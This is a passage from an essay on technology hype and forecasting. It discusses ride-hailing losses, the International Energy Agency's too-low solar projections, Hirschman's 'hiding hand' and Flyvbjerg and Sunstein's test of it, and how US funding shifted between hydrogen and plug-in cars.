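Big losses show that investors were paying for growth, not necessarily that they had been fooled. A ride-hailing company that charges less than a trip costs is betting that it can raise prices later. Its passengers get cheap rides in the meantime, so society has not lost the whole $7 billion. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, but the office-sharing company WeWork, another of Funk's examples, filed for bankruptcy that year.

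Funk would judge a technology by asking who already uses it, how its costs compare with those of what it replaces, and whether anything is bringing those costs down. Ride-hailing did badly on the last question because better phones do not make a car or driver more productive. But Funk also counted solar cells and electric cars among the overhyped technologies, even though solar cells had been getting cheaper for decades. He thought that hardly anything outside information technology, except perhaps batteries, was improving fast enough to justify long-term optimism.

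### Solar power and forecasts that were too low

The world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power capacity in 2009. That year the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a main scenario in which capacity would reach 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, fourteen years early, and by the end of 2023 it had about 1,400 gigawatts, nearly six times the agency's figure for 2030. Greenpeace, which many energy experts regarded as hopelessly optimistic, had projected 921 gigawatts for 2030, which was also too low.

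The agency's scenario assumed no new government policies and was not a forecast, although many people used it as one. Even so, the evidence available in 2009 supported a higher figure. Solar capacity had grown by more than 35% a year since 2000, and the scenario implied that growth would immediately drop to an average of 12%. The price of solar panels had fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of production for about three decades. Nobody could be sure that this would continue, but the agency had little reason to make an abrupt slowdown its central case. It raised its figures repeatedly in later outlooks, but they were still too low.

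By the same test as for over-claims, this was under-claiming, which can do as much damage. A government that believed the 2009 scenario had less reason to prepare its electricity grid for solar power and more reason to approve a gas or coal plant meant to run for forty years.

Solar forecasts and hydrogen roadmaps probably differ partly because of who made them. Companies that wanted to sell hydrogen cars helped write the roadmaps, while the solar forecasts came from an official agency, which worries more about looking foolish than about raising money. One example can't establish that explanation, but it does show that a funder who automatically marks down every forecast will sometimes mark down one that is already too low.

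### Whether little would start without inflated hope

One argument for high expectations is that they direct and coordinate work on an unfinished technology. According to Van Lente, they also give a project legitimacy, which helps an engineer justify spending years on it and a ministry justify funding it. Bareis and colleagues add that a shared picture of the future can help people coordinate even when they distrust each other and regard every promise as a sales tactic, because each can still see what the others are trying to achieve.

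All of this supports having expectations, but not necessarily inflated ones. Computer chip makers coordinated for decades around targets they mostly met. Defenders of hype must also argue that accurate expectations would have been too low to get worthwhile projects started.

The economist Albert Hirschman made that claim in 1967, in an essay on what he called the "hiding hand". He had studied eleven development projects financed by the World Bank. One was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, built to pulp the bamboo of the nearby hills. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered, which it does only once in several decades, and died. The managers had to bring in bamboo by river from villages across the country, import pulp and look for faster-growing plants. They ended up with a more varied supply than they had planned.

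Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had known about the flowering. People underestimate the difficulties ahead, but they also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, and the two errors can cancel out. They start because they don't foresee the difficulties, and they become inventive once they have spent too much to turn back. Hirschman noticed that promoters help hide the difficulties by presenting a new and difficult project as a copy of something that has already worked elsewhere.

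Hirschman's planners deceived themselves as well as others, so the hiding hand is a better defence of sincere optimism than of promises the speaker privately doubts, like those some quantum physicists admitted making. His sample was also small, and all eleven projects had got far enough for a visiting economist to see.

### What hype takes from other projects

Critics of hype argue that the money and attention it attracts could have gone to other things. Bareis and colleagues list the risks as poor policy decisions, misdirected funds, neglect of more urgent problems and damage to trust in science. The evidence for these risks is mostly argument, and few researchers have measured them.

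US spending on plug-in and hydrogen cars illustrates how rivals to a hyped technology can lose funding. The Department of Energy raised its annual spending on plug-in cars from $17 million in 1990 to $102 million in 1995, then cut it by half by 2003. Its annual spending on hydrogen and fuel cells rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, but by 2013 had fallen to less than a third of that. Researchers on both technologies had to build up teams and then break them up. Melton and colleagues warn that such switching can delay or even reverse learning.

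Hydrogen hype probably held back the electric car, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The figures do not show that it caused a decade's delay. Funding for plug-in cars had started to fall before hydrogen became fashionable, and California had relaxed its sales quota in 1996. Makers of phones and laptops were also paying for better lithium-ion batteries the whole time.

Funk describes a different kind of crowding out, in which everyone backs the same version of an idea. Ride-hailing firms all raced to become the largest taxi service, when they could have worked with public transport authorities and used their data to run buses of different sizes on routes that changed with the traffic. His alternative might have failed too, but hardly anyone with money tried it.

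### A test of the hiding hand

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). They compared forecast costs or benefits with actual ones for 2,062 projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013, including roads, railways, dams, bridges and power plants. If Hirschman was right that people solve the problems they failed to foresee, benefits should typically exceed their forecasts by more than costs do.

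Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found instead that costs were on average 39% higher than planners had forecast, while benefits were roughly a tenth lower. Hirschman's pattern held in 22% of projects. In the other 78%, the planners' ignorance led them to take on projects that turned out worse than they expected. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call this the malevolent hiding hand and see it as a large-scale case of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to go better than similar ones have gone.

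The sample is far larger than Hirschman's, but Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had cost data for 1,603 projects and benefit data for 786, so only about 330 can have had both. Flyvbjerg published a companion paper on the same data, and several scholars replied to it in the journal *World Development* in 2018. Lavagnon Ika called the test a straw man, because Hirschman was writing about difficulties and creative solutions, not only about budgets. Graham Room objected that Hirschman cared about what a country learns from a project, which a comparison with the original forecast leaves out. Flyvbjerg answered that the planning fallacy was still the better explanation of the data.

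Ika and Room are right that the test is narrow, but Hirschman said that the hidden difficulties and the hidden ingenuity roughly balance, and if they do, there should be some sign of it in costs and benefits. The results make it hard to believe that ingenuity usually makes up for the difficulties.

These results are weaker evidence of whether the projects were worth building. Suppose planners forecast a cost of 100 and benefits of 160, and the project has the average overrun and shortfall. It costs 139 and yields 144, a net gain of 5, though the test counts it against Hirschman. With forecast benefits of 120, the same errors would produce a loss of 31. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured each project against its own forecast, so their test cannot distinguish these cases. They also could not include good projects that planners abandoned after an honest estimate, which are the ones Hirschman worried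 about.

Roads and dams also differ from new technologies in a way that supports the defenders of hype. The five-hundredth road costs about as much as the first, whereas each generation of solar panels helped make the next one cheaper. An early solar farm could therefore lose money and still benefit everyone who built one later, but the farm's own costs and revenue would not reflect that benefit.

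But solar power did not need inflated official forecasts to get started. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed a fixed price for solar electricity for twenty years. Legislators had high hopes for solar and some campaigners had higher ones, but the guarantee meant that farmers could install panels without sharing that optimism. German electricity customers paid heavily for the guarantee through their bills, but they could see this cost and argue about it, unlike the harm from exaggerated claims.
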